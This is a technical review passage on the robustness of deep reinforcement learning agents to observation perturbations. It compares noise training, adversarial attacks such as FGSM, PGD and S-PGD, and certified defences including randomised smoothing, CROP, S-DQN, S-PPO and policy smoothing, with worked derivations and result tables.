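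These calculations assume simple, linear responses, so they predict where noise training will fail but can't replace a test, which could be run with existing tools. The Gaussian disturbance in *Robust Gymnasium* has an adjustable mean that would add a bias, though the HalfCheetah experiments set it to zero. Liu and colleagues designed a set of simple perturbations that need no access to the network. One pushes every reading further from zero, another pushes every reading towards zero, a third pushes all readings in one random direction at each step, and a fourth picks a direction for each reading separately. On HalfCheetah, every variant they tried lowered the reward of agents trained without noise using five standard algorithms. Running the same set against noise-trained agents would show whether the benefit of noise training extends to biased and correlated errors.

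### The 2017 attacks on noise-trained agents

Kos and Song re-trained their Pong agent with either uniform noise (maximum β of 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM perturbations (size ε of 0.001 or 0.005). They then attacked it with FGSM at sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Before re-training, noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect on the agent, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely reduced its score. FGSM attacks succeeded with far smaller perturbations. Re-training on either noise or FGSM perturbations gave some resistance to FGSM. Agents re-trained on FGSM also withstood perturbations much larger or smaller than those in training. Kos and Song call the results preliminary. They plot the scores without stating the number of runs, so the paper gives no reliable figure for how much reward noise training preserved.

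The random noise was also much larger than the attacks. A 42 × 42 frame has 1,764 pixels, so noise with β = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 2.4, compared with 0.21 for an FGSM perturbation of size 0.005. Because the noise was never negative, three quarters of its squared length came from a uniform brightening of the frame by 0.05, which a network can cancel by adjusting a few constants. The remainder had a standard deviation of about 0.03 per pixel, nearly six times the σ_train of 0.005 that Wu and colleagues later chose for GaussAug. A positive result at β = 0.1 is therefore weak evidence about an agent trained with Gaussian noise at that σ_train.

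Kos and Song also mapped the agent's preferred action around one frame. They moved the frame along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, then coloured each point by the action the network chose most often in seven samples. The areas of a single colour were small and scattered before re-training, and seemed to become even more so after re-training with either random noise or FGSM. They should have grown if re-training had moved the boundaries between actions further away. One frame can't represent a whole game, but the map shows no sign that noise had smoothed the policy.

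Two related studies from the same year do not isolate the effect of random observation noise. Behzadan and Munir trained agents on FGSM perturbations, so any resistance the agents gained is evidence for adversarial training. Mandlekar and colleagues worked on control tasks and experimented with both gradient-based and random perturbations. According to Khraishi and Okhrati, the gradient-based method used the gradient of the loss to perturb both the observations and physical properties such as mass and friction. When the physics changes along with the observations, a gain in robustness cannot be credited to observation noise alone.

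More recent work has not settled how noise-trained agents perform under attack. Rodić and, separately, Gu and colleagues compared agents trained with and without noise, but they tested them with random noise rather than against an attacker. Andam and colleagues trained attackers against other methods, and such attackers would be a much harder test than FGSM. Their attackers reversed some earlier rankings among methods designed for the worst case, so a result based on one single-step attack from 2017 deserves little confidence.

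### How a test can flatter the defence

FGSM can miss a harmful perturbation even when it has the right direction, because it always moves each pixel by the full ε. Suppose the agent takes a wrong action only when the perturbation along the gradient direction is between 0.002 and 0.004. The three sizes Kos and Song tested, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, are all outside this range, so the attacks would fail and the agent would look robust. PGD with small steps could find the error at 0.003. A scattered map of actions like Kos and Song's makes this kind of miss more likely, so re-training may have made FGSM less effective without making the agent much safer.

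A sensible minimum when testing with PGD is to add steps until further ones do no significant extra damage, as Liu and colleagues did. A learned attacker that plans ahead is a harder test.

Kos and Song recognised that re-trained agents might still be vulnerable to attacks based on slower optimisation, but noted that such attacks are often too slow to use against an agent in play. However, in another of their experiments, an attacker who computed an FGSM perturbation once every ten frames and reused it in between did as much harm as one who computed a new perturbation for every frame. If perturbations from slower attacks can be reused in the same way, the attacker has ten times as long to compute each one.

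An attack can lower an agent's reward more than random noise does without using gradients. Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose how to perturb the observations of a PPO agent controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The language model had to keep the noise between 0.2 and 0.8, and its noise lowered the reward more than uniform random noise from the same range. An agent's success against random noise, even when that noise is strong, is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform against deliberately chosen noise.

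Counting changed actions is a poor substitute for measuring reward. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects, so an attack can change the agent's action without affecting the game. An agent can also lose many points even when a defence prevents 95% of action changes, if the remaining 5% all occur just as the ball reaches the paddle.

Low clean reward distorts Rodić's robustness score, which is the average return over all noise levels divided by the return without noise. An agent that earns 500 without noise and declines steadily to 250 at the strongest noise averages 375, so it scores 0.75. An agent that earns 200 throughout scores a perfect 1.0, although it earns less than the first agent at every noise level. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of reward lost, which has the same weakness.

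Comparing raw rewards under noise does not fully show which agent is more robust, because a more skilful agent can lose more reward and still score higher. You, Liu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, which tests a method that rewards predictable movement and uses no training noise. On the task Hopper Stand, their agent scored 933 without noise and SAC scored 683, so a higher score under noise could reflect that 250-point head start. They also point out that the same increase in noise may moderately harm an agent with clean observations, do more harm to one already coping with some noise, and barely affect one that has already failed. They therefore compared the methods separately on Walker Stand, where all three had similar scores without noise (983, 980 and 985). Researchers could compare noise-trained agents in the same way, by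 choosing tasks or stopping points at which the clean rewards match and plotting reward against noise level from zero upwards.

Their experiments also show that an agent's performance under one kind of disturbance can be a poor guide to its performance under another. In a simulated task in which a robot arm slides a plate, the agent trained by You and colleagues succeeded in 98% of trials when the robot's parts were 1.75 times as heavy as in training, but in only 29% with observation noise of 0.05. SAC succeeded in 93% and 46%, respectively. A test of changed mass alone would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order for observation noise.

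All these comparisons are unreliable because they rest on few training runs. Khraishi and Okhrati report five SAC runs without noise on Humanoid, which varied so widely that a standard 95% confidence interval for the true average extends from about 1,700 to 6,400. Most of their averages with noise on that task fall inside this interval. More test episodes would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from differences between training runs.

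Trying many settings and reporting the best one adds another bias. Khraishi and Okhrati tested 90 settings, covering 15 kinds of noise at six rates. The best setting for SAC on Humanoid was Gaussian observation noise of 0.001 at every step, which beat training without noise by 1,392 points. If none of the 90 settings had any effect, and their averages varied as much as the baseline's, the best would still be expected to land roughly 2,100 points above the true average by luck. This estimate is rough because returns on this task seem to have a ceiling near 5,500, but it shows why the best setting needs a second test with new training runs. Wu and colleagues also chose their σ_train of 0.005 for its performance under attack, so a fair score for that agent requires attacks that were not used to choose it.

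### A cheap baseline or false confidence

Noise training is attractive mainly because it takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computation, and the Highway results suggest that it can nearly double the return of an agent with very noisy sensors. It is also a useful control for more demanding defences. Adversarial training both alters the agent's observations and chooses alterations that point in harmful directions. Comparing it with training on random noise of the same size shows how much of the benefit comes from the harmful directions. Goodfellow and colleagues ran this control on image classifiers and found that nearly all of the benefit came from those directions.

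Noise-trained agents do best when tested with Gaussian noise, which is also the easiest test to run. A developer who trains and tests with Gaussian noise will probably see an improvement and may conclude that the agent is robust in general. Neither theory nor the experiments so far support that conclusion. The improvement may disappear if a sensor is biased, and an attacker can search for the perturbations that random draws almost never produce.

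Noise training is a reasonable choice when the designer has measured the sensor's errors and they are close to independent and Gaussian. If attacks are a realistic threat, there is too little published evidence to rely on noise training alone. A convincing test would use multi-step PGD and learned attackers against several independently trained noise-trained agents, and compare their total reward under attack with that of ordinary agents that earn similar reward without perturbations.

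## Averaging over noise at decision time to certify single actions

Randomised smoothing, which adds noise when the agent acts, comes from image classification. In the version that certifies single actions, the agent feeds many noisy copies of each observation to its network and acts on the average result.

### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier returns most often when x carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose the top class comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every perturbation of ℓ2 length below

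R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is 2.33σ. For an unsmoothed network that errs on 1% of noise draws, the smallest perturbation that changes the decision also has this size, but only if the gap between the network's outputs is linear in the input. A smoothed classifier is guaranteed to withstand any perturbation smaller than R, whatever function the network computes, because a linear boundary is the worst case.

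The formula does not require access to the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was provably correct on 49% of test images under every perturbation shorter than 0.5.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which uses one batch of noise draws to find the most common class and a second batch to compute a lower bound on its probability. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, whereas interval bounds hold with certainty.

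### Matching the noise in training

A certificate is only useful if the base network performs well on noisy inputs. If its votes are spread across several actions, p₁ and p₂ get closer and R shrinks towards zero. R can also be large when most votes go to a bad action, and the agent then plays badly and consistently. At σ = 0.1, the noise on a four-frame Pong input has an ℓ2 length of about 17, and a network trained on clean screens has seen no comparable noise in training.

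Gaussian-augmented training with σ_train = σ is the simplest remedy. Training with a larger σ_train is not automatically safer, because noisy copies at different values of σ lie in different thin shells around the clean observation, and training the network in one shell does not necessarily make it perform well in another.

The certificate is computed the same way however the base network is trained. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training and attributes its larger certificates entirely to the better base classifier. It also describes σ as the setting that trades accuracy for robustness.

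### The certificate for a Q-function

A DQN puts out Q-values instead of class labels. Wu and colleagues therefore average the Q-values themselves, in a method they call CROP-LoAct. For each action a, the smoothed value is

Q̃(s, a) = E[ clip(Q(s + Δ, a), V_min, V_max) ],  Δ ~ N(0, σ²I),

where clipping replaces any value outside the range from V_min to V_max with the nearer end of the range. The agent takes the action with the highest smoothed value. Rescaling the smoothed values so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1 gives q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the runner-up. The certified radius is

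r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

To derive it, consider how fast an attacker can change one of these averages.

1. Let f be the clipped and rescaled Q-value of one action, and let q = E[f(s + σz)], where z is standard Gaussian noise. Moving the observation in a direction u of length 1 changes q at the rate (1/σ) · E[f(s + σz) · (u·z)].
2. The function f lies between 0 and 1 and averages q. Under these constraints, the rate is highest if f equals 1 on the noise draws that lie furthest along u and 0 on all others. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density.
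3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at q is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(q)). Multiplying the two shows that Φ⁻¹(q) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the value of q.
4. A perturbation δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(q₁) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(q₂) by at most the same amount. The runner-up cannot overtake until 2‖δ‖₂/σ equals the difference between them, which happens at ‖δ‖₂ = r.

The remaining actions start further behind than the runner-up, so they cannot overtake earlier.

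The radius contains σ as a factor, but more noise does not always give a larger radius. At σ = 0.1, averages of 0.7 and 0.5 give r = 0.026. If doubling σ blurs the Q-function so much that the averages become 0.62 and 0.57, r falls to 0.013.

### Why the Q-values need clipping

Step 2 fails without limits on f. Suppose an action's Q-value is 0 on almost every noisy copy but 1,000,000 in a region that noise reaches once in ten million draws. The region adds 0.1 to the average, and a sample of 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss it. A perturbation slightly shorter than σ can raise the chance of reaching the region to one in 100,000. The region then adds 10 to the average, which may make the agent choose this action. If Q-values are clipped at 10, the region adds only 0.0001 under the same perturbation.

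Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown. Wu and colleagues estimate its bounds, V_min and V_max, from the Q-values along sampled episodes. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) object in *Breaking the Barrier* that the true range is probably wider, because it is impossible to visit every state, and that the certified radius could then be far too large.

CROP's certificate holds for any choice of V_min and V_max because its agent acts on clipped values, which cannot leave that range. The objection would be correct for an agent that acts on unclipped values.

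If the range is too narrow, several good actions reach the upper limit and the agent cannot tell them apart. If it is too wide, the rescaled values crowd together. In an example from Sun and colleagues with smoothed values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noise samples, the certified radius is 0.086 for a range from −3.5 to 3.5 but only 0.007 for a range from −10 to 10.

### A worked example with sampling error

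For σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is (0.1/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.7) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)) = 0.05 × (0.524 − 0) = 0.026, if the averages q₁ and q₂ are exact.

Wu and colleagues estimate them from m = 10,000 noise draws and correct for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. With α = 0.05, an estimate is too high by more than

√(ln(1/α) / 2m) = √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.0122

with a probability of at most 5%, and the same holds for an estimate that is too low. The corrected calculation uses 0.6878 for the best action and 0.5122 for the runner-up, which gives r = 0.023.

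Averages of 0.62 and 0.60 yield no certificate. The correction lowers the first to 0.608 and raises the second to 0.612, so the runner-up might be the better action. Any certificate requires a gap larger than twice the correction, or about 0.024. With 100 draws instead of 10,000, the gap would have to exceed 0.24, about a quarter of the network's range.

A radius of 0.023 is small for a Pong agent. Spread evenly over the input, it allows each pixel to change by only about a thirtieth of one brightness level. If each perturbed frame stays in the stack for four steps, the stack contains four perturbations of length ε, which combine to a length of 2ε, so the attacker may change each new frame by only 0.0115.

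The certificate holds for the exact average, but the agent estimates that average from a fresh sample each time it acts. When a perturbation's length is just under r, the two smoothed values may be almost equal, so sampling error can determine which action the agent takes. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when a vote is too close, but an agent must act during a game, so Wu and colleagues let it take the leading action even without a certificate.

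Sampling is also far too slow to play Pong in real time, because the 10,000 passes through the network took 2 to 9 seconds per decision.

### From single actions to a bound on reward

As with computed bounds, an attack cannot change the reward if ε is below the radius at every step of the episode. Wu and colleagues handle larger perturbations with CROP-LoRe, which searches every trajectory the episode could follow.

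The search starts with a list of radii at each state, one for each alternative action. The radius for the third-best action, for example, comes from the same formula with that action's average in place of q₂. Comparing ε with the list shows which actions an attacker might be able to cause. CROP-LoRe then builds a tree:

1. Start from the initial state and add a branch for every action possible at this ε.
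2. Let the environment take each action, compute the radii at the state it leads to, and branch again until the end of the horizon.
3. Record the lowest total reward of any path. No attack of size ε at each step can push the reward below it.
4. Raise ε to the smallest stored radius not yet reached, add the branches this makes possible, and update the lowest reward.

CROP-LoRe's bound stays constant as ε rises and can drop each time ε reaches another radius. The bound covers all paths through the tree. RADIAL's greedy worst-case reward is an estimate because it follows a single path through a similar tree.

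CROP-LoRe's running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. If two actions are possible at each of 200 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ paths. CROP-LoRe skips some paths by storing the states it has already explored. In games without negative rewards, it also abandons a path as soon as its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. Even so, the running time varied from a few hours to four or five days. Wu and colleagues limited the horizon to 200 steps on the Atari games and 10 steps on CartPole and Highway. In their Pong example, a point takes about 80 steps, so the bound covers the first two or three points of a game played to 21.

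The environment must also be deterministic and allow the search to return to earlier states, as a simulator does. Each bound applies to only one initial state.

Wu and colleagues put the chance that the whole bound is correct at (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states at which the attacker may act. With α = 0.05 and N = 200, that chance is 0.0035%. They argue that N is usually small in practice, but their threat model allows a perturbation at every step.

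The remedy adds little to the necessary gap, because the sampling correction depends on α only through its logarithm. Reaching 95% confidence for all six Q-values at 200 states requires α = 0.00004, which raises the gap from 0.024 to 0.045. For a million states, the gap is 0.061.

### Freeway and Pong under CROP

Wu and colleagues applied CROP-LoAct over ten 500-step episodes to agents trained with several methods. On Freeway, GaussAug's certified radius stayed low at every level of smoothing noise σ, and its reward without an attack fell rapidly as σ grew. Ordinary and adversarially trained DQN agents followed the same pattern. The best σ for GaussAug and the ordinary agent was about 0.1.

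Agents trained against worst-case perturbations did much better. RADIAL's radius peaked at 1.6 when σ = 1.0. For SA-DQN trained with either PGD or relaxation, the radius kept growing up to σ = 4.0, the largest value tried, where it exceeded 2.0. Neither method lost much reward at these noise levels.

This comparison does not test Gaussian-augmented training with matched noise. Wu and colleagues trained their GaussAug agent at σ_train = 0.005 and smoothed it with σ up to 1.0, 200 times as large. At σ = 1.0, a typical noise vector is as long as the distance between an all-black input and an all-white one. An agent trained at σ_train = 1.0 might have learned to use the little information that survives such noise, or might have failed to learn the game. RADIAL and SA-DQN did not train on this noise either, so their results do show that worst-case training can make agents tolerant of noise as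 a side effect.

The very large radii on Freeway are questionable, though. Suppose a car covers 12 pixels and differs from the road by a quarter of the brightness range. Erasing it from four frames takes a perturbation of length 0.25 × √48 ≈ 1.7, so an agent with a certified radius of 2.0 must choose the same action whether or not that car is on the road.

Further results add to this doubt. Sun and colleagues smoothed an ordinary DQN, SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR at σ = 0.1, and all four scored 22.2 ± 2.2 on Freeway without an attack. The identical averages and spreads suggest that the four agents took the same actions, and the simplest explanation is that they moved up at every step. The version of RADIAL that reacted to almost nothing scored about the same, 21.75. Wu and colleagues saw no such loss of reward, although they measured only the first 500 steps. Counting how often each smoothed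 agent waits or moves back would show whether it is robust or just ignores the traffic.

Pong tolerates far less noise. Values of σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods, and SA-DQN with relaxation had the largest radii. For every method, the radius was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, increased as the ball came back, was highest around the moment the agent hit it, and dropped once the opponent had missed. The Q-values of the actions differ most when the choice decides a point, so the certificate is strongest at the moments a well-timed attack would target.

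CROP-LoRe produced a similar ranking on Freeway, with RADIAL first, then the two versions of SA-DQN, then adversarial training, then GaussAug. The bounds are low, partly because the horizon is short. At ε = 1.2, for example, RADIAL had a guaranteed reward of 2 with σ = 0.75 and 1 with σ = 1.0. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small σ and a small range of ε.

In the two tasks with few inputs, CARRL, which chooses actions by computed lower bounds on their values, performed best on CartPole as σ increased and on Highway at small σ.

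### S-DQN puts a denoiser before the Q-network

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier smoothed agents are hardly usable. At σ = 0.1, an ordinary DQN's score on Pong fell from 21.0 to −20.8 without any attack, and SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR all fell to −21. On RoadRunner at σ = 0.05, the ordinary DQN dropped from 48,320 to 29,640 and RADIAL from 39,620 to 13,420.

They blame adding smoothing to a finished agent without further training. This describes the CROP agents, but Kumar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each smoothing level. The Pong test is also harsh, since its σ is several times the range Wu and colleagues recommend for that game.

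S-DQN, their method for DQN agents, leaves a trained Q-network unchanged and places a denoiser D in front of it. The denoiser is a convolutional network trained to recover the clean screen from the noisy one.

1. Add noise to the observation s and take the action with the highest Q(D(s + noise), a), or occasionally a random one.
2. Store the clean observation, the action, the reward and the clean next observation.
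3. Sample a batch from the memory and add new noise to each s.
4. Compute a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between D(s + noise) and s.
5. Compute a Q-learning loss, comparing Q(D(s + noise), a) with the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is clean and r is the reward.
6. Update D to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

The second loss matters because a denoised image can have a small reconstruction error and still lack details the agent needs to play. In Pong, the ball covers so few pixels that erasing it would add little to this error. The Q-learning loss penalises such a mistake if it changes the value of the action. The target stays steady during training because the Q-network is fixed and the target uses clean observations.

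S-DQN chooses actions by counting votes instead of averaging Q-values. Each noisy copy of the observation counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Each action's share of the votes lies between 0 and 1, so the radius formula applies directly, without clipping or an estimated range.

Voting can give a much larger radius than averaging Q-values. Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10 across the game, and "up" has a Q-value of 5.1 and "down" 5.0 on every noisy copy of the observation. "Up" gets every vote, but the averages, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are 0.51 and 0.50, which are too close for a certificate even with 10,000 samples.

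But voting doesn't account for how much better one action is than another. If "jump" beats "wait" by 1 on 60% of the noisy copies and loses by 10 on the other 40%, "jump" wins the vote even though "wait" is better by 3.4 on average.

### Attacking an agent that votes

Ordinary PGD computes its gradient at a noise-free observation, but the smoothed agent always acts on noisy ones. Sun and colleagues therefore built the noise into their attack, S-PGD. Each step adds new Gaussian noise, passes the result through the denoiser and the Q-network, and uses the gradient to adjust the perturbation so that the agent's current choice becomes less likely. Over many steps, the perturbation comes to work against most noise draws.

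The difference is large on some games. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.05, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's score on Freeway from 34.0 to 32.0, but S-PGD lowered it to 6.6. On RoadRunner, the reward was 17,740 under PGD and 0 under S-PGD. Testing a smoothed agent only against ordinary PGD may therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

The table shows average rewards over five episodes. Sun and colleagues used S-PGD against the smoothed agents and PGD against the others.

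| Agent | Pong: none / 0.03 / 0.05 | Freeway: none / 0.03 / 0.05 | RoadRunner: none / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0 / 0 | 48,320 / 0 / 0 |
| ordinary DQN, smoothed without training | −20.8 / −21.0 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 0 / 0 | 29,640 / 0 / 0 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / −20.2 / −21.0 | 32.6 / 22.8 / 21.0 | 39,620 / 15,500 / 620 |
| S-DQN on ordinary DQN | 20.4 / 20.2 / 18.4 | 34.0 / 28.0 / 6.6 | 47,480 / 0 / 0 |
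| S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 / 21.0 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 32.6 / 32.0 | 39,380 / 25,640 / 13,020 |

The denoiser restores nearly all of the clean reward lost to smoothing. Its effect on robustness depends on the game, but combining it with RADIAL produces the strongest agent in all three games. An attack size of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, far more than the one level (1/255) at which researchers usually train and test RADIAL.

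The certificates cover much smaller perturbations. With 100 votes, S-DQN on RADIAL had an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.104 on Pong, 0.113 on Freeway and 0.058 on RoadRunner. These values are close to the maximum, because the Hoeffding correction limits the radius to 1.16σ even if all 100 votes agree. That limit is 0.116 for Pong and Freeway and 0.058 for RoadRunner. Because votes are counts, the exact binomial bound that Cohen and colleagues use would raise the limit to 1.89σ with the same 100 samples.

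Sun and colleagues compare these figures with CROP's and report a radius of zero for most CROP agents. However, they also used 100 samples for CROP, which then needs a gap of a quarter of the Q-range to certify a positive radius. More of those radii might be positive with the 10,000 samples that CROP originally used.

A positive radius may be of little use if the agent plays badly. On Pong, smoothed SA-DQN was the only CROP agent with a positive radius. Its radius of 0.0615 was almost the same as the 0.0619 of S-DQN on an ordinary DQN, but the agent lost every game 21–0.

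Fewer votes make the agent faster. On Pong, reducing the votes from 100 to five cut the time per step from 0.115 to 0.009 seconds and lowered the clean score from 21.0 to 20.4. But five votes cannot support a certificate at this confidence level, even if they are unanimous, because the sampling correction alone is more than one half.

### Was the denoiser necessary?

A fair comparison with Gaussian-augmented training would apply the same smoothing to a DQN trained with σ_train = σ. Sun and colleagues ran the closest experiment, removing the denoiser from S-DQN. Without an attack, the resulting agents scored −21.0 on Pong, 0 on Freeway and 960 on RoadRunner. They conclude that S-DQN is hard to train without a denoiser.

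This is a reason for caution about training a DQN directly at σ_train = 0.1, but it isn't conclusive. S-DQN trains for only 300,000 frames, which may be enough to train a denoiser in front of a finished agent but too few to teach a Q-network to handle strong noise. A longer run, or one that raised σ_train gradually, might have done better.

Sun and colleagues found that PPO tolerates Gaussian noise better than DQN, so S-PPO trains the policy directly on noisy observations, without a denoiser. At each step, the policy network receives several noisy copies of the observation. For each copy, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the action, such as the force at one joint. S-PPO takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations, then draws the action from the resulting Gaussian. One misleading copy barely affects the median, which helps when there are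 few copies.

The update uses the same medians. S-PPO redraws the noise during updates, which can distort PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities, but a median over several noisy copies varies less than a single noisy output. After training, the agent uses the median of the means directly as its action.

The next table isolates the benefit of training with the noise. Each cell gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward across four attacks. The smoothing noise was σ = 0.2 in the two main tasks, Walker and Hopper.

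| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO, smoothed only when acting | S-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 4,301 / 275 | 3,582 / 401 | 4,552 / 944 |
| Hopper | 3,321 / 695 | 3,211 / 707 | 3,583 / 995 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 / −489 | 5,272 / −490 | 5,140 / 2,648 |
| Ant | 6,141 / −1,817 | 6,106 / −1,817 | 5,654 / 474 |
| Humanoid | 4,913 / 153 | 4,875 / 153 | 6,956 / 265 |

Smoothing an agent trained without noise barely helped under the strongest attack. Training with the same noise raised the lowest reward on every task, most clearly on HalfCheetah. But the agents are still not safe, since their lowest rewards on Walker and Humanoid are a small fraction of their clean rewards.

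Combining S-PPO with Zhang and colleagues' penalty worked far better on Walker, where the lowest reward was 4,026. More thorough testing may lower that figure, because Andam and colleagues found that attackers trained with too few settings can miss serious weaknesses. One "optimal" attack in this study raised an agent's reward from 4,897 to 5,010, so at least that attacker had not learned its task.

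Continuous actions also need a different certificate, because even a tiny perturbation shifts a joint force slightly. Sun and colleagues bound the shift. If the perturbation has length at most ε, each component of the median action stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs on unattacked noisy copies. For σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The guarantee is useful if the network's outputs vary little under noise.

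To compare agents, they divide the width of this interval by 2ε. On Hopper, this ratio was 4.19 for an ordinary PPO agent smoothed only when acting and 1.62 for S-PPO, so training with noise made the certified interval less than half as wide. On Walker, however, S-PPO combined with RADIAL had a slightly wider interval than RADIAL with smoothing added afterwards, 8.67 compared with 7.96.

### Training for the certificate, or acting without it

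Sun and colleagues said their next step was to use certificates during training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) pursues this idea by making a larger certified radius an aim of training. Noise training enlarges the radius only indirectly, by teaching the network to perform well on noisy copies of observations.

Smoothing still reduces clean performance in newer applications. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) concerns agents that must reach their goals without colliding. Policies with smoothing added after training had the largest average certified radius, 0.207. But smoothing any of the tested policies at σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% even without an attack.

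The paper therefore recommends deploying the policy without smoothing and uses the certified radius to check how smooth the trained policy is. This avoids the loss in performance but gives up the guarantee, which covers only an agent that votes over noisy copies of its observation when it acts.

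## Certifying the total reward of an agent that acts on noisy observations

CROP-LoRe bounds an agent's total reward by searching a tree of possible episodes, and the tree becomes too large within a few hundred steps. Policy smoothing, a method by Kumar and colleagues, avoids this search by using the results of ordinary play to bound the outcome of the whole episode. The bound holds even if the attacker changes some of the agent's actions.

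### One noise draw per step

For each new observation s, the agent draws one Gaussian noise vector Δ with standard deviation σ and takes the action π(s + Δ). Each decision takes a single pass through the network, without averaging or voting, but the agent may act differently when it sees the same state again. Training uses the same noise distribution (σ_train = σ).

The guarantee is probabilistic because the noise makes the agent's actions random. If the agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, the theorem gives a lower bound on its probability of winning against any attacker with episode budget B. The attacker may react to everything that has happened so far, including earlier noise, but it cannot see noise the agent has yet to draw.

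### An attacker who reacts to earlier noise

A smoothed classifier receives one input, so an attack only shifts the centre of a Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues use a two-step example to show why the classifier's certificate fails for an episode when we join all its observations into one long vector and treat the attack as a shift of length B.

Suppose each observation is a single number. The attacker adds 0.6B at the first step and watches what the agent does. If the action reveals that the first noise draw was positive, the attacker adds 0.8B at the second step, and if it was negative, the attacker subtracts 0.8B. The perturbations have a total length of B either way, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. But the pairs of noisy observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, because the attack moves the two halves of the distribution in different directions, so the classifier's proof doesn't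 apply.

The environment causes a similar problem even without a clever attacker. Noise at the first step can change the agent's action, which changes the true state and therefore the next observation.

### From any attacker to one shifted number

The proof avoids both problems by tracking what is added to each observation instead of the observation itself. Let η_t = δ_t + Δ_t be the sum of the attacker's perturbation and the agent's noise at step t. An episode's record consists of its states, observations, actions and the sums η_t.

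1. **Remove the attacker's own randomness.** After any given history, an attacker who chooses at random can do at least as well by always using the perturbation that leaves the agent the lowest chance of winning.

2. **Compare each record's probability with and without the attack.** Given the same history and the same sums, the environment and the agent behave identically in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. Only the Gaussian terms remain:

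   ratio = exp( Σ_t (2 δ_t·η_t − ‖δ_t‖²) / 2σ² ).

3. **Find the worst possible game.** The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, covers all events that have probability p without the attack. The one with the lowest probability under attack contains exactly the records whose ratio is below some threshold. In the worst game, then, the agent wins on these records and loses on all others.

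4. **Spend the whole budget.** If the attacker has some budget left, lengthening the last perturbation can only lower this worst-case probability.

5. **Turn the last perturbation.** Once the history is fixed, the last perturbation is a fixed vector, and the boundary of the worst event is flat in the space of the last noise draw. The probability that Gaussian noise falls on one side of a flat boundary depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its direction. The last perturbation can therefore point along the first coordinate without changing the worst-case probability. In the two-step example, −0.8B becomes +0.8B and the two halves rejoin into a single Gaussian.

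6. **Merge the last two steps.** The last perturbation no longer depends on the noise drawn one step earlier, so the last two perturbations form one fixed vector. Again only its length matters. The proof moves all of that length into the first coordinate of the earlier step and sets the last perturbation to zero.

7. **Repeat back to the start.** This leaves an attacker who adds B to the first coordinate of the first observation and then does nothing.

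Only one Gaussian number now matters, with standard deviation σ and a mean of 0 without the attack or B with it. The worst event is that this number stays below σΦ⁻¹(p), which has probability p without the attack. With the attack,

P(win) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Reacting to earlier noise gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of steps or the size of the observation, except through p.

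Kumar and colleagues construct a game for which the bound is exact, which proves that no better general formula exists. The game lasts one step and gives a reward only if the agent takes a particular action, which it does when the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. A tighter guarantee would need assumptions about the game or the policy. Real games are rarely this sensitive to perturbations, so the bound will often be pessimistic.

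### What the formula guarantees

| Chance of winning without an attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 2.5σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 11% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 43% |

An agent that wins 95% of its games without an attack is thus guaranteed to win 74% at B = σ and 36% at B = 2σ. A small increase in the win rate without an attack can greatly raise the guarantee. For example, an increase from 95% to 99% more than doubles the guaranteed win rate at B = 2.5σ.

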